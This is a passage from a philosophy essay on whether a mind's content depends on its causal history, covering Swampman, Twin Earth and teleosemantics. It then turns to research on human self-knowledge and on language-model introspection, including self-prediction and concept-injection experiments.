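Suppose instead that Swampman thinks exactly what Davidson thought. This is consistent with the claim that the causal past fixes the mind, because that claim allows people with different pasts to think alike. But the claim would be false if the same storm also turned another tree into a replica of a Greek fisherman, and each replica thought as his original did. The two replicas would then differ in mind but not in recorded history or causal past, since neither has had any inputs and neither was formed by evolution, learning or design.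 Swampman therefore counts against the behaviour profile as what fixes the mind if he has no thoughts, and against both the record and the causal past if he does.

### Water and its double

Davidson was building on a less extreme case from Putnam (1975). *The meaning of 'meaning'* imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man called Oscar lived on Earth and his exact double lived on Twin Earth. They had the same feelings and thought in the same words. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each man used it for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around him. If a traveller had handed Oscar a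 glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong, although chemists could not have detected the mistake for about another 50 years.

The two men receive the same signals through their senses, so they have the same recorded history if the record is taken at the senses. They also have the same behaviour profile, since each would respond in the same way to any drink or any chemist's report. Only the sources of the signals differ. Like the robots at the two drinks machines, the Oscars are evidence against the claim that either the record or the profile fixes intentionality, but not against the claim that the causal past does.

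Oscar's double can't be an exact copy, because people consist largely of water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He admits he can't tell an elm from a beech, and imagines a double on a planet where people have switched the two words. When both men say "elm", Putnam means elms and his double means beeches. Here the difference comes from other speakers, who taught each man the word and can tell the trees apart.

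Davidson thought that if the two Oscars swapped planets without knowing it, each would be wrong when he next said "Here's a glass of water". That suggests that past surroundings matter more than present ones, at least for a while. One could reply that in 1750 "water" meant any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, so both men were right all along. Putnam called it absurd to think that a double's psychological state would differ at all, and said the difference was in what the words mean. Davidson thought their beliefs must differ too, because people use words to express beliefs.

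Even if Davidson was right about this, Twin Earth shows only that the past helps determine *which* thing a thought is about. The claim that someone without a past has no thoughts is much stronger.

### The frog and the pellet

Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts because Swampman had learned nothing. Teleosemantics, which ties content to biological or learned function, gives another reason to deny it, usually based on evolution. Its standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The target is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. The fly and the pellet put the frog's brain into the same state, R. As with the crumpled paper that looked like a cat, R can't simply be about whatever causes it, or the frog could never make a mistake.

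Natural selection offers a way to separate the causes. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. If R has a function, it can also fail to perform it, and those failures can count as errors. Teleosemanticists agree on this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about how a function gives a state its content.

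Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He illustrated a difficulty with this using sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull towards magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down to the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up instead, which kills them. The bacteria have made an error if the function of their magnets is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature represents something at a distance only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. This would deny content to senses that work from birth, and he later stopped treating such learning as necessary for content.

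Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state R, which is the frog's tongue-snapping system. R helps that system feed the frog, and in the past it did so only when there was food where the frog snapped. She therefore thinks that R means there is frog food there, and that a frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet.

Paul Pietroski objected to this approach with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a new brain state in response to red. They enjoy the sight of red, so every morning they climb a hill to see it, and this happens to save them from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the new state means there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red. It would mean this even in a kimu that had never seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag surrounded by snorf.

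Karen Neander thinks R means *something small, dark and moving*. Selection can favour a visual system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it, and a frog's eyes can't detect nutrition. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet sees it correctly but is unlucky. The frog would make an error if R occurred in response to something large. This can happen when frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

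| If R means... | Snapping at a fly | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| frog food | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| something small, dark and moving | right | right | right | wrong |

Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't decide between these meanings. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies, snapping at small, dark, moving things is exactly as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. This counts against *fly*, because a beetle would have fed the frog just as well. But it doesn't decide between the other two meanings, because the frog got its food *by* responding to small, dark, moving things. Similarly, a gene might change an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets the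 animal take up more oxygen, climb higher and find richer grass, and each of these effects helps the gene spread. The difficulty resembles Kripke's problem about plus and quus, with past selection in place of past sums. Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content of a frog's mental state indeterminate.

Teleosemanticists think history *grounds* content, but they disagree about which part of the past matters. Suppose a second population of frogs had the same eyes, brains and tongues as the first, but their ancestors lived on pondweed and benefited from snapping only because it got rid of biting insects. If a frog from each population received the same inputs, the two would have the same record, profile and wiring. Millikan's theory implies that R is about food in one frog and about pests in the other, whereas Neander's implies that R has the same content in both.

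David Papineau applies the approach to goals. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing, and that a belief's content is what has to be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and a certain belief send you to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. But people often want sex without wanting babies, even though the desire may have evolved because it led to babies. Selection also can't have favoured a new desire, such as the desire to dance around a magnolia tree with carrots for horns, which probably nobody has ever had. Papineau can reply that people build new desires out of concepts that already have content, but then he has to explain which desires work this way.

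### Does Swampman think?

Selection did not shape Swampman's brain, so on these theories its states have no function or content. Most people find this very hard to believe. On interpretivism, he has beliefs because his behaviour makes sense. He also has them on Pelczar's input-output functionalism. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends teleosemantics but admits how odd its implication for Swampman seems. Perhaps Swampman can't think about Nelson's Column, since he has had no contact with it, but surely he can notice that the water he is standing in is wet and that he would be better off on the bank.

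Consciousness makes the result harder to accept. Many philosophers think that a person's experience depends only on the present state of the body. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which is a state with content. Dretske was willing to say that Swampman isn't conscious either.

Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, fully accepts the result and says that Swampman "thinks not at all". She had described a similar accidental double in 1984. She argues that we can learn about frogs by dissecting one because frogs are copies of earlier frogs, and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Human psychology can generalise about people for the same reason. But Swampman isn't a copy of earlier people, and the things a swamp might produce by accident range gradually from people to starfish and the Eiffel Tower. She also argues that nothing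 makes one use of his brain correct and another incorrect, so if it would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking is.

The point about species gives her conclusion little support, because Martians might think without belonging to our species. The conclusion depends instead on the premise that an activity without a purpose isn't thinking, which is close to what her opponents deny.

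Another of Millikan's arguments is stronger. Suppose one of Swampman's thoughts is about Davidson's wife. What he actually does can't make it about her, because he may one day mistake her sister for her and never find out. The fact that he would recognise her can't make it about her either, because he wouldn't recognise her in a good enough disguise, and he would also "recognise" a stranger who looked just like her. To exclude these cases, we have to count only normal conditions, and Millikan argues that only history could determine which conditions are normal for him.

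This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a behaviour profile and present surroundings together fix content. But it shows at most that there is no fact about *whom* Swampman has in mind. His thought that he is cold doesn't have to pick out one woman from all her possible lookalikes, so it may not need a history in the same way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander defends her view by arguing that an appearance of design can mislead us. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye results from evolution, so we habitually assume that it has a function. We would assume the same of an accidental eye, even though it had no function. She also points out that biologists define species by descent, so Swampman isn't human, and says that philosophers shouldn't change that definition. Millikan asks why anything important should follow from how biologists use a word.

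To support the point about design, Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a car identical to his old one, except that its fuel gauge doesn't move. We might say the gauge is broken, but nobody designed it to do anything. That seems right, but Swampman is more like an accidental gauge that does move with the fuel, and a driver could rely on it without asking how it came to exist.

### The comparison with water

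In 2001, a question from a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, led Papineau to a different defence. Sundt-Ohlsen asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat if they have no plans or relationships to lose. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau agrees that it would clearly be wrong. He says we care about the role that beliefs and desires play in someone's life. In the actual world, states with a history of selection play this role, just as H₂O is the liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst. A traveller dying of thirst in a desert would be delighted to find XYZ, a different liquid that also quenches thirst, but this casts no doubt on the claim that water is H₂O. In an imaginary world, other states might play the role of beliefs, and whether to call them "beliefs" is a question about English.

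This answers the student and lets Papineau say that Swampman has beliefs. But he also gives up the claim that the causal past fixes content in every possible case, and keeps it only for creatures that actually exist.

By 2022 he had returned to the stronger claim that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". He was replying to Peter Schulte, who had objected that the comparison with water fails. Schulte argued that being H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, but a brain state's history doesn't explain what the state does now. Its present physical make-up explains that, and Swampman's brain has the same make-up.

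Papineau replies that the essence of a kind explains why its members share a set of features. Copies of *Moby-Dick* share all their words because they come from one original. Swifts, bats and dragonflies evolved separately as insect-catchers, but they all have keen senses and can swoop because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in the air. Systems that represent things also share many features. They have a range of states for a range of circumstances, recognise the same object from different angles, build complex representations from simpler ones and adjust through conditioning. Such systems evolved many times, and eyes alone evolved dozens of times. Papineau concludes that a common selection pressure explains why these features go together, and that to represent something is to be in a state that this kind of selection produced.

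The explanation is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't obviously follow. Papineau argues in the same way that nothing is an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it to be one. A swift that formed by accident in a swamp would then not be an aerial insectivore, even while it flew around eating insects. It seems better to say that selection explains why aerial insectivores exist, and that catching insects in flight makes something one. One could likewise say that selection explains why there are things that represent, but isn't what makes them represent.

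In the 2001 paper, Papineau also gives a practical reason for classifying mental states by their history. If someone is using an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, it helps to know that it began as a bicycle, because this explains its quirks. This reasoning works badly for Swampman, because the best way to predict his quirks would be to study Davidson's life, which isn't his own history.

### Duplicates without a miracle

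Papineau's first defence depends on Swampman being imaginary, and he conceded that plenty of actual Swamppeople would refute the theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that evolution has produced many real creatures in a similar position. Suppose an animal has a mutation that puts her brain into a new state whenever a snake is near, and the state makes her jump back. None of her ancestors had this state, so selection has not yet favoured it, and teleosemantics implies that it isn't about snakes. She survives, and her young inherit the state. They react to snakes exactly as she does, but theirs has a short history of selection, so it can be about snakes. Every kind of representation that evolved must have first appeared in a creature like her.

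Peters also cites a difficulty that Graham Macdonald raised in 1989. If the mother's state didn't represent snakes, representing snakes can't be what helped her survive, so it can't be what selection favoured.

A teleosemanticist can accept both points. The first organ that pumped blood had no function yet, and selection favoured it for pumping, not for having the function of pumping. Similarly, selection may have favoured jumping away from snakes, and a state that causes the jump may come to represent snakes only once it has that history. Denying content to one state of a startled animal is also much easier than denying all thought to a man who talks. But on this view, having content gives the young no advantage over their mother. Peters thinks this is especially damaging to theories like Dretske's, which make consciousness depend on content. If the mutation produced the first conscious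 state, the mother would lack consciousness and her young would have it, but they would all behave alike.

Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes how a person could come about by accident without breaking any law of nature. A computer generates a random string of 0s and 1s and treats each pair of digits as one of the four bases of DNA. A machine builds the DNA, and technicians put it into a cell that can grow into an embryo. This would nearly always fail, but it could produce a human being, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. A clone of Davidson would be different, because its DNA would be a copy of his and its brain would inherit the functions of a human brain. Sebastián compares the clone to a painting by a machine that follows a list of the brushstrokes in Picasso's *Guernica*, and Randoman to a painting by a machine that makes random brushstrokes and happens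 to produce the same picture.

Randoman is still extremely improbable. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so the chance of getting any particular one at random is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 1.8 billion. Many other genomes would also work, but not enough to make success at all likely. Sebastián answers that the case only has to be possible under the laws of nature, however improbable it is.

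More importantly, Randoman grows up, unlike Swampman. He learns to talk, goes to school and perhaps writes a thesis on biological functions. One day he goes into a shop to buy what he thinks are strawberries, finds that they are raspberries, buys peaches instead, and later explains that he made a mistake. On Davidson's theory he has thoughts, because he learned his words from the things they stand for. If a theory requires evolution for some kinds of content, it implies that he lacks them.

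Sebastián argues that such theories face a dilemma. If we can fully explain what Randoman says and does without supposing that he represents anything, we can explain our own behaviour in the same way, and we don't need representations to explain it. If we can't, then Randoman has representations without an evolutionary history. Someone could accept the first alternative and say that representations help explain why our brains are built as they are, though psychologists mostly believe in representations because they seem to explain what people do.

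### Functions without history

An obvious remedy is to keep functions but drop the history. Papineau describes two theories of this kind, and Swampman could have beliefs under either. According to success semantics, a belief is true in the circumstances where acting on it would satisfy the agent's desires, and a desire is for whatever outcome typically results from it and makes it go away. The other theory defines a state's function as its current contribution to the organism's flourishing.

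These theories face a dilemma too. If a part's function is simply what it is disposed to do, it can't malfunction, and Kripke's objection about people who are disposed to make mistakes applies again. If its function is what helps the organism in its present surroundings, content can change when only the surroundings do. Peters gives an example in reply to a proposal by Michael Tye. An animal runs away from harmless creatures, which only wastes energy, so on Tye's proposal the state that makes it run isn't about them. Then the creatures catch a disease that would kill the animal. Running away is now useful, so the state comes to be about them, although the animal and its behaviour haven't changed.

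It may be better to accept that content can change in this way, since Twin Earth already suggests that surroundings affect content. Tye also requires the organism to have functioned well in its surroundings for long enough, which would prevent very sudden changes. But this requirement makes content depend partly on history again, even if only on the organism's own.

### How soon could he start?

Davidson thought that Swampman would eventually have thoughts, once he had acquired a history connecting his words with things. It isn't clear how long that would take. A child acquires a disposition to say "house" by seeing houses and hearing people talk about them. But Swampman already has this disposition, and the first house he sees merely triggers it. If triggering it is enough, he could be thinking about mud and trees within a minute. If houses must have *produced* the disposition, he might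 have to forget the word and learn it again.

Some teleosemanticists count learning as a kind of selection, so for them, whether Swampman has thoughts depends on feedback. Suppose he grabs a branch to pull himself out of the water, and it holds. His brain strengthens the connections that guided his hand, so they persist partly because a branch was there. This might take only seconds. However, Peters doubts that the most basic perceptual states could get their content by learning, since nobody has to learn to see a red, round thing as red and round. Millikan's view seems to rule out Swampman getting any content by learning, because she derives the functions of learned states from those of evolved learning mechanisms, and his mechanisms didn't evolve. If so, Swampman might never have a thought, though his distant descendants could.

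Any theory on which the duplicate starts to think only later implies that he will say "It's wet" one day without meaning anything by it and mean it on a later day, though no one could notice a change. An unnoticed change isn't absurd in itself, since a woman can become an aunt without noticing. But becoming an aunt doesn't affect what she does until she hears about it, whereas we usually suppose that thoughts affect what people do.

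### False memories or none

Swampman will seem to remember Davidson's childhood and wedding. These can't be real memories, because he wasn't there. If they have content, he wrongly believes that he went to school and got married. If they have no content, he has no mistaken beliefs about himself, only brain states that would have been part of a self-model in someone with a past.

The answer may differ between parts of the self-model. Swampman's brain also contains what looks like a model of his body. The four-legged robot had to build its body model from a record of its movements, but Swampman has an accurate one without any such record, and he uses it to reach for the branch. If the lightning had made his arm 10 cm shorter than the model represents it, he would miss, and it would be natural to say the model was wrong about his arm. Millikan would reply that nothing makes missing the branch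 a failure for him. This is probably where her view is hardest to accept, since he seems to be trying to get out of the water.

The story of his life depends much more on the past. His apparent memory of the wedding can be about Davidson's wife only if something connects it with her, and at first she merely looks like the woman in it. Once he has moved into the house and come to know her, his words "my wife" could begin to refer to her. The apparent memory, which had been about nobody in particular, might then become a false belief about her and himself. Searching his memory wouldn't reveal any of this, because everything would seem just as it had to Davidson, so he would have to learn it from someone who saw the lightning.

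## A language model tested for self-knowledge beyond its recorded answers

Swampman would have to ask a witness about his own past. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that ordinary people often learn about their own attitudes in a similar way. According to his *self-perception theory*, when people's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they infer what they like or believe from their behavior and its circumstances, as an observer would. If all self-knowledge worked this way, people could know themselves only from their recorded history.

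The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* reports that most philosophers think people have some special method of knowing their own mental states that nobody else can use, commonly called *privileged access*. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text, are in some ways easier to test for privileged access than people are. Researchers can train another model on a language model's recorded answers, ask both models the same questions, and alter the original model's inner states directly.

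### How well people know themselves

Bem reinterpreted an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959). Students spent an hour on very dull tasks. The experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. When an interviewer later asked for their real opinion, those paid $1 rated the tasks 1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, and those paid $20 rated them −0.05. Festinger thought that lying for so little money made the students uncomfortable, and that they changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem thought they reasoned, as an observer would, that someone who praises a task for $1 probably likes it, whereas $20 is enough to explain the praise. When he described the experiment to other students, their guesses about the participants' opinions showed the same pattern.

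However, observers can get the right answer without using the participants' method. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) gave students a placebo pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Students who freely agreed usually moved towards the view they had defended, but those who believed the pill would make them tense did not. They presumably felt tense and blamed the pill, so a feeling that no observer had seems to have affected what they concluded about themselves.

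Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often don't know why they do things. In one study, 52 people chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argue that if people looked from left to right and tended to favour whatever they had seen last, position affected only the order of inspection. Someone who said that the last pair seemed better made could then have been right about the immediate cause of their choice.

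In another study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows (1977) compared participants with outsiders, as later tests of language models do. They asked students to judge a job applicant from a file, and varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would influence a judgement. The two groups largely agreed, but neither was accurate except about judgements of the applicant's intelligence. The students seem to have answered from the same general ideas about people as the outsiders.

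Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed that people will even explain choices they didn't make. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times they used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. Participants noticed the swap at the time on 13% of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious, the figure was no more than 26%. One participant explained a choice by saying "I like earrings", although the woman they had really chosen wore none. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. In a 2012 study, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed two statements in a survey about moral questions, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers as their own.

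In later experiments with faces, participants who accepted the wrong photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. This fits Bem's theory, because they seem to have treated what they believed they had done as evidence of what they liked. The result is also compatible with the claim that recorded history fixes self-models, because the photograph a person receives is one of her inputs. Two people who point to the same face but receive different photographs therefore have different records.

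None of this rules out privileged access in people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour, while others have to rely on their expressions, words or physiological measurements. Similarly, someone who silently thinks of the seven of clubs can name the card, though nothing she has done so far reveals it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are currently thinking and feeling, but denied that they can observe the processes that cause their judgements and choices.

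Privileged access also need not involve looking inwards. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same evidence as if they had asked whether there *will* be one, rather than examining your mind for a belief. Nobody else can find out your opinion this way, because considering the evidence tells them only what they themselves think.

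### Training an outsider on the same record

A language model can seem to know its own state when it is only reading its own text. One team found that a model could correctly identify its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, after writing a sentence. Aoki and colleagues describe a later study in which the model usually reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Another model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well. The first model was therefore in the same position as an outside observer, as Bem thought people often are when they judge their own states.

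To look for something more, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a second model as the outsider. In one of their comparisons, the target was Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and the outsider was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test has four steps:

1. Record how Llama responds to a large number of prompts.
2. Train Llama to answer hypothetical questions about those responses, such as what the second character of its response to a certain prompt would be.
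3. Train GPT-4o to answer the same questions about Llama, using the same recorded behaviour.
4. Ask both models about Llama's responses to new prompts.

Both models learn from the same record. If Llama predicts itself better, it may be using something that isn't in the record. Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

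The most likely explanation is that Llama simulates itself, working out internally how it would respond to the prompt and then reporting the second character. This resembles Evans's account of belief, since the model answers a question about itself by considering the question it would face. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a sceptic suggested that the trained models simply read "what would the third letter of your response be?" as "what is the third letter of the answer?". A defender replied that a model shows at least minimal introspection if it does this reliably where its answers differ from other models'. They seem to agree on what the model does but not on whether to call it introspection.

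*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more damaging objection. GPT-4o might be bad at predicting Llama simply because the two models differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. A fairer test would compare the target model's predictions of itself with those of a nearly identical model. The paper makes comparisons of this kind for judgements about grammar, and finds no sign that a model has special access to its own knowledge.

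In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues repeated the two-model test with more varied questions. They used an automated system to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and test what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. Each such experiment gives a question to ask a model about itself: would this change to the prompt have changed your behaviour?

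The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 23,944 such questions about themselves. They also trained each model on the same number of questions about the other. On more than 1,300 new questions about each target, the other model did as well as the target did at predicting itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, also did as well, with only the transcript of the conversation and no training on the target's record.

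These questions may be harder to answer by self-simulation. A model asked how its response to a prompt would begin can work out that response. But to say whether a change to the prompt would have mattered, it has to imagine a different prompt while the original is still in its context. Binder and colleagues had also found no advantage for self-prediction when the question was whether a user's opinion would sway the answer. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did find an advantage on such questions with the same two small models. Karvonen's team suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that a model facing varied questions needs much more training before any privileged information helps.

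*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that even without special training, models predict themselves better than other models predict them. The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the answers of the model they were predicting, so a record of those answers might have been enough for them to predict it equally well.

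One test required more than simulating the next few words. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 difficult moral dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning step by step, what it would choose after such reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Someone who says "I'm tempted to refuse, but I'll probably agree once I've thought about it" shows the same kind of knowledge. Another explanation is that asking for a prediction made the model consider the dilemma more broadly.

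### Weights that the training text never mentioned

People can sometimes say what matters to them in a choice, such as that they care more about light than about space when they look for a flat. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this. They invented 100 choosers, including a Macbeth who buys condos and a Thor who buys refrigerators. Each cared about five features of the thing he was buying, with a random weight from −100 to 100 for each feature. The chooser always took the option with the higher score:

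score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each *x* is how much of a feature the option has, on a common scale, and each *w* is the weight for that feature. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −80, and is choosing between two condos that are otherwise equal. The first has 0.9 for height and 0.2 for area, so it gets 54 − 16 = 38 points from these two features. The second has 0.3 and 0.1, so it gets 18 − 8 = 10, and Macbeth chooses the first.

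The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser. The training text contained the options and the choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the models then made new choices on each chooser's behalf and reported how heavily they were weighing each feature. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Without the training, the same models' correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for choosers whose weights the models had never seen stated.

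The text didn't state the weights, but the choices implied them. The researchers estimated each model's weights by applying a standard statistical method to its choices, and any outsider with those choices could do the same. So the experiment shows that a model can state something that its training conveyed only through examples, but not that it has self-knowledge beyond what its record determines. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices might have given a model a tendency to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, as well as a tendency to choose as he would.

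In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for the difference between these possibilities inside a network. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices. After 1,000 steps, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Some smaller models learned to choose well but tended to report the opposite of how they chose.

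The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, building one member of each pair on the 1,000-step version and the other on the 3,000-step version. They trained both on the same choices by one new character. Both chose well, with correlations of at least 0.9, but only the one built on the 3,000-step version reported its weights accurately. The researchers also measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two tasks relied on more similar parts in the accurate models (average similarity 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). Reporting depended most on layer 38 of the network in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

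These pairs may be the closest real examples of two agents that behave alike but differ in self-knowledge. If both members of a pair have faced the same choices and picked the same options, and nobody has yet asked either about its weights, their records match, but only one can describe its own preferences. Their behaviour profiles differ, since they would answer a question about their weights differently. Their causal pasts also differ, because one is built on a version with three times as much training.

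### Thoughts that a researcher puts in

A more direct test changes a model's inner state without changing the text. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic published the method, called *concept injection*, in 2025. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers that its parts pass to one another, while it processes text about a concept such as bread, and subtract the activations for neutral text. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly stands for the concept. They later add it to the activations at one layer while the model is reading something else:

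h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the normal activation, *h′* is the altered one, and α sets the injection's strength. The model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and does so on half of the trials, and then answers whether it detects one and what the thought is about. At the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correctly detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

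Someone who saw only the text before the model's answer could not tell which trials contained an injection, so a correct answer depends on information from inside the network. The method therefore guarantees privileged access, though the model may not recognise what it has detected.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models could partly make out the injected concept,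 their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" when the concept was bread.

Two further experiments support this conclusion. When the researchers made the injected word appear as the model's own earlier reply, the model became much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at detecting an injection. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it named the concept far less often. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway, which may explain many of its correct answers.

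Injections also make models agree with strange claims. At one setting where Qwen often detected injections, it said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either claim, so Lederman and Mahowald think it does detect something. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, since the model seems to notice that something happened and then makes up what it was.

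In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also questioned whether the model was detecting the injection. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on every trial with an injection, so a correct answer could depend on either the injection or the unusual state. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

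| Trial | A detector of tampering would report | A detector of anything unusual would report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | no injection | no injection |
| Ordinary prompt with an injection | injection | injection |
| Prompt about an obsession | no injection | injection |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on ordinary prompts with and without injections, but often reported an injection when the prompt was about an obsession. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

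Misjudging the source of a thought doesn't rule out introspection. A woman with a tune in her head may not know whether she remembered it or just heard it through a wall, but she knows the tune is there. Singh and colleagues accept this, but they argue that true introspection requires a state *about* another state, and that a correct report can come from something simpler, such as a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The difference is like that between robot code that represents the robot's body and code that only predicts its camera pictures. They also re-examined two other studies in which models seemed to predict labels based on their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text, or just two words from it, did about as well, so those studies had not shown privileged access.

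Later in 2026, Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can *control* their inner states. They asked four models to keep repeating one sentence while trying to raise a score, which the researchers secretly calculated from the models' activations. Because the text stayed the same, a model could raise its score only by changing its activations. The effects were small and inconsistent.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which a model reads nine sentences and has to say which one the researchers tampered with. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The fully trained version of the open model OLMo 3 32B was right up to 89.6% of the time. But very early in training, when the model was still guessing, a simple classifier that read its activations could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time. The classifier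 did better than chance even on a network with random connections. The tampering thus leaves a trace that is very easy to detect, so a model could report it without having any general ability to inspect its own workings.

### What accurate self-reports would settle

If Binder's explanation is right and Llama can predict itself by simulating its own answers, it could describe what it would do in situations that its record doesn't cover. Similarly, if an agent like the one in CoinRun could talk, it might correctly say that it would run past a coin in the middle of the level, even though everything it had done so far was compatible with stopping there. Such self-knowledge goes beyond a finite record but not beyond the behaviour profile, which already includes what the agent would do in that level. Naphade and colleagues define introspection as the ability to compute facts about one's own policy,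 or behaviour profile.

No self-report could show that a mind goes beyond its behaviour profile, since a report is an output and the profile includes every report the agent would make. Two agents with the same profile would get the same score on every test of self-knowledge, even if one of them were Block's table. This also holds for concept injection, where the model answers differently after the same text. While the injection lasts, the network would respond differently to many possible prompts, so it has a different profile. If we count the injection as an input instead, the runs with and without it have different records.

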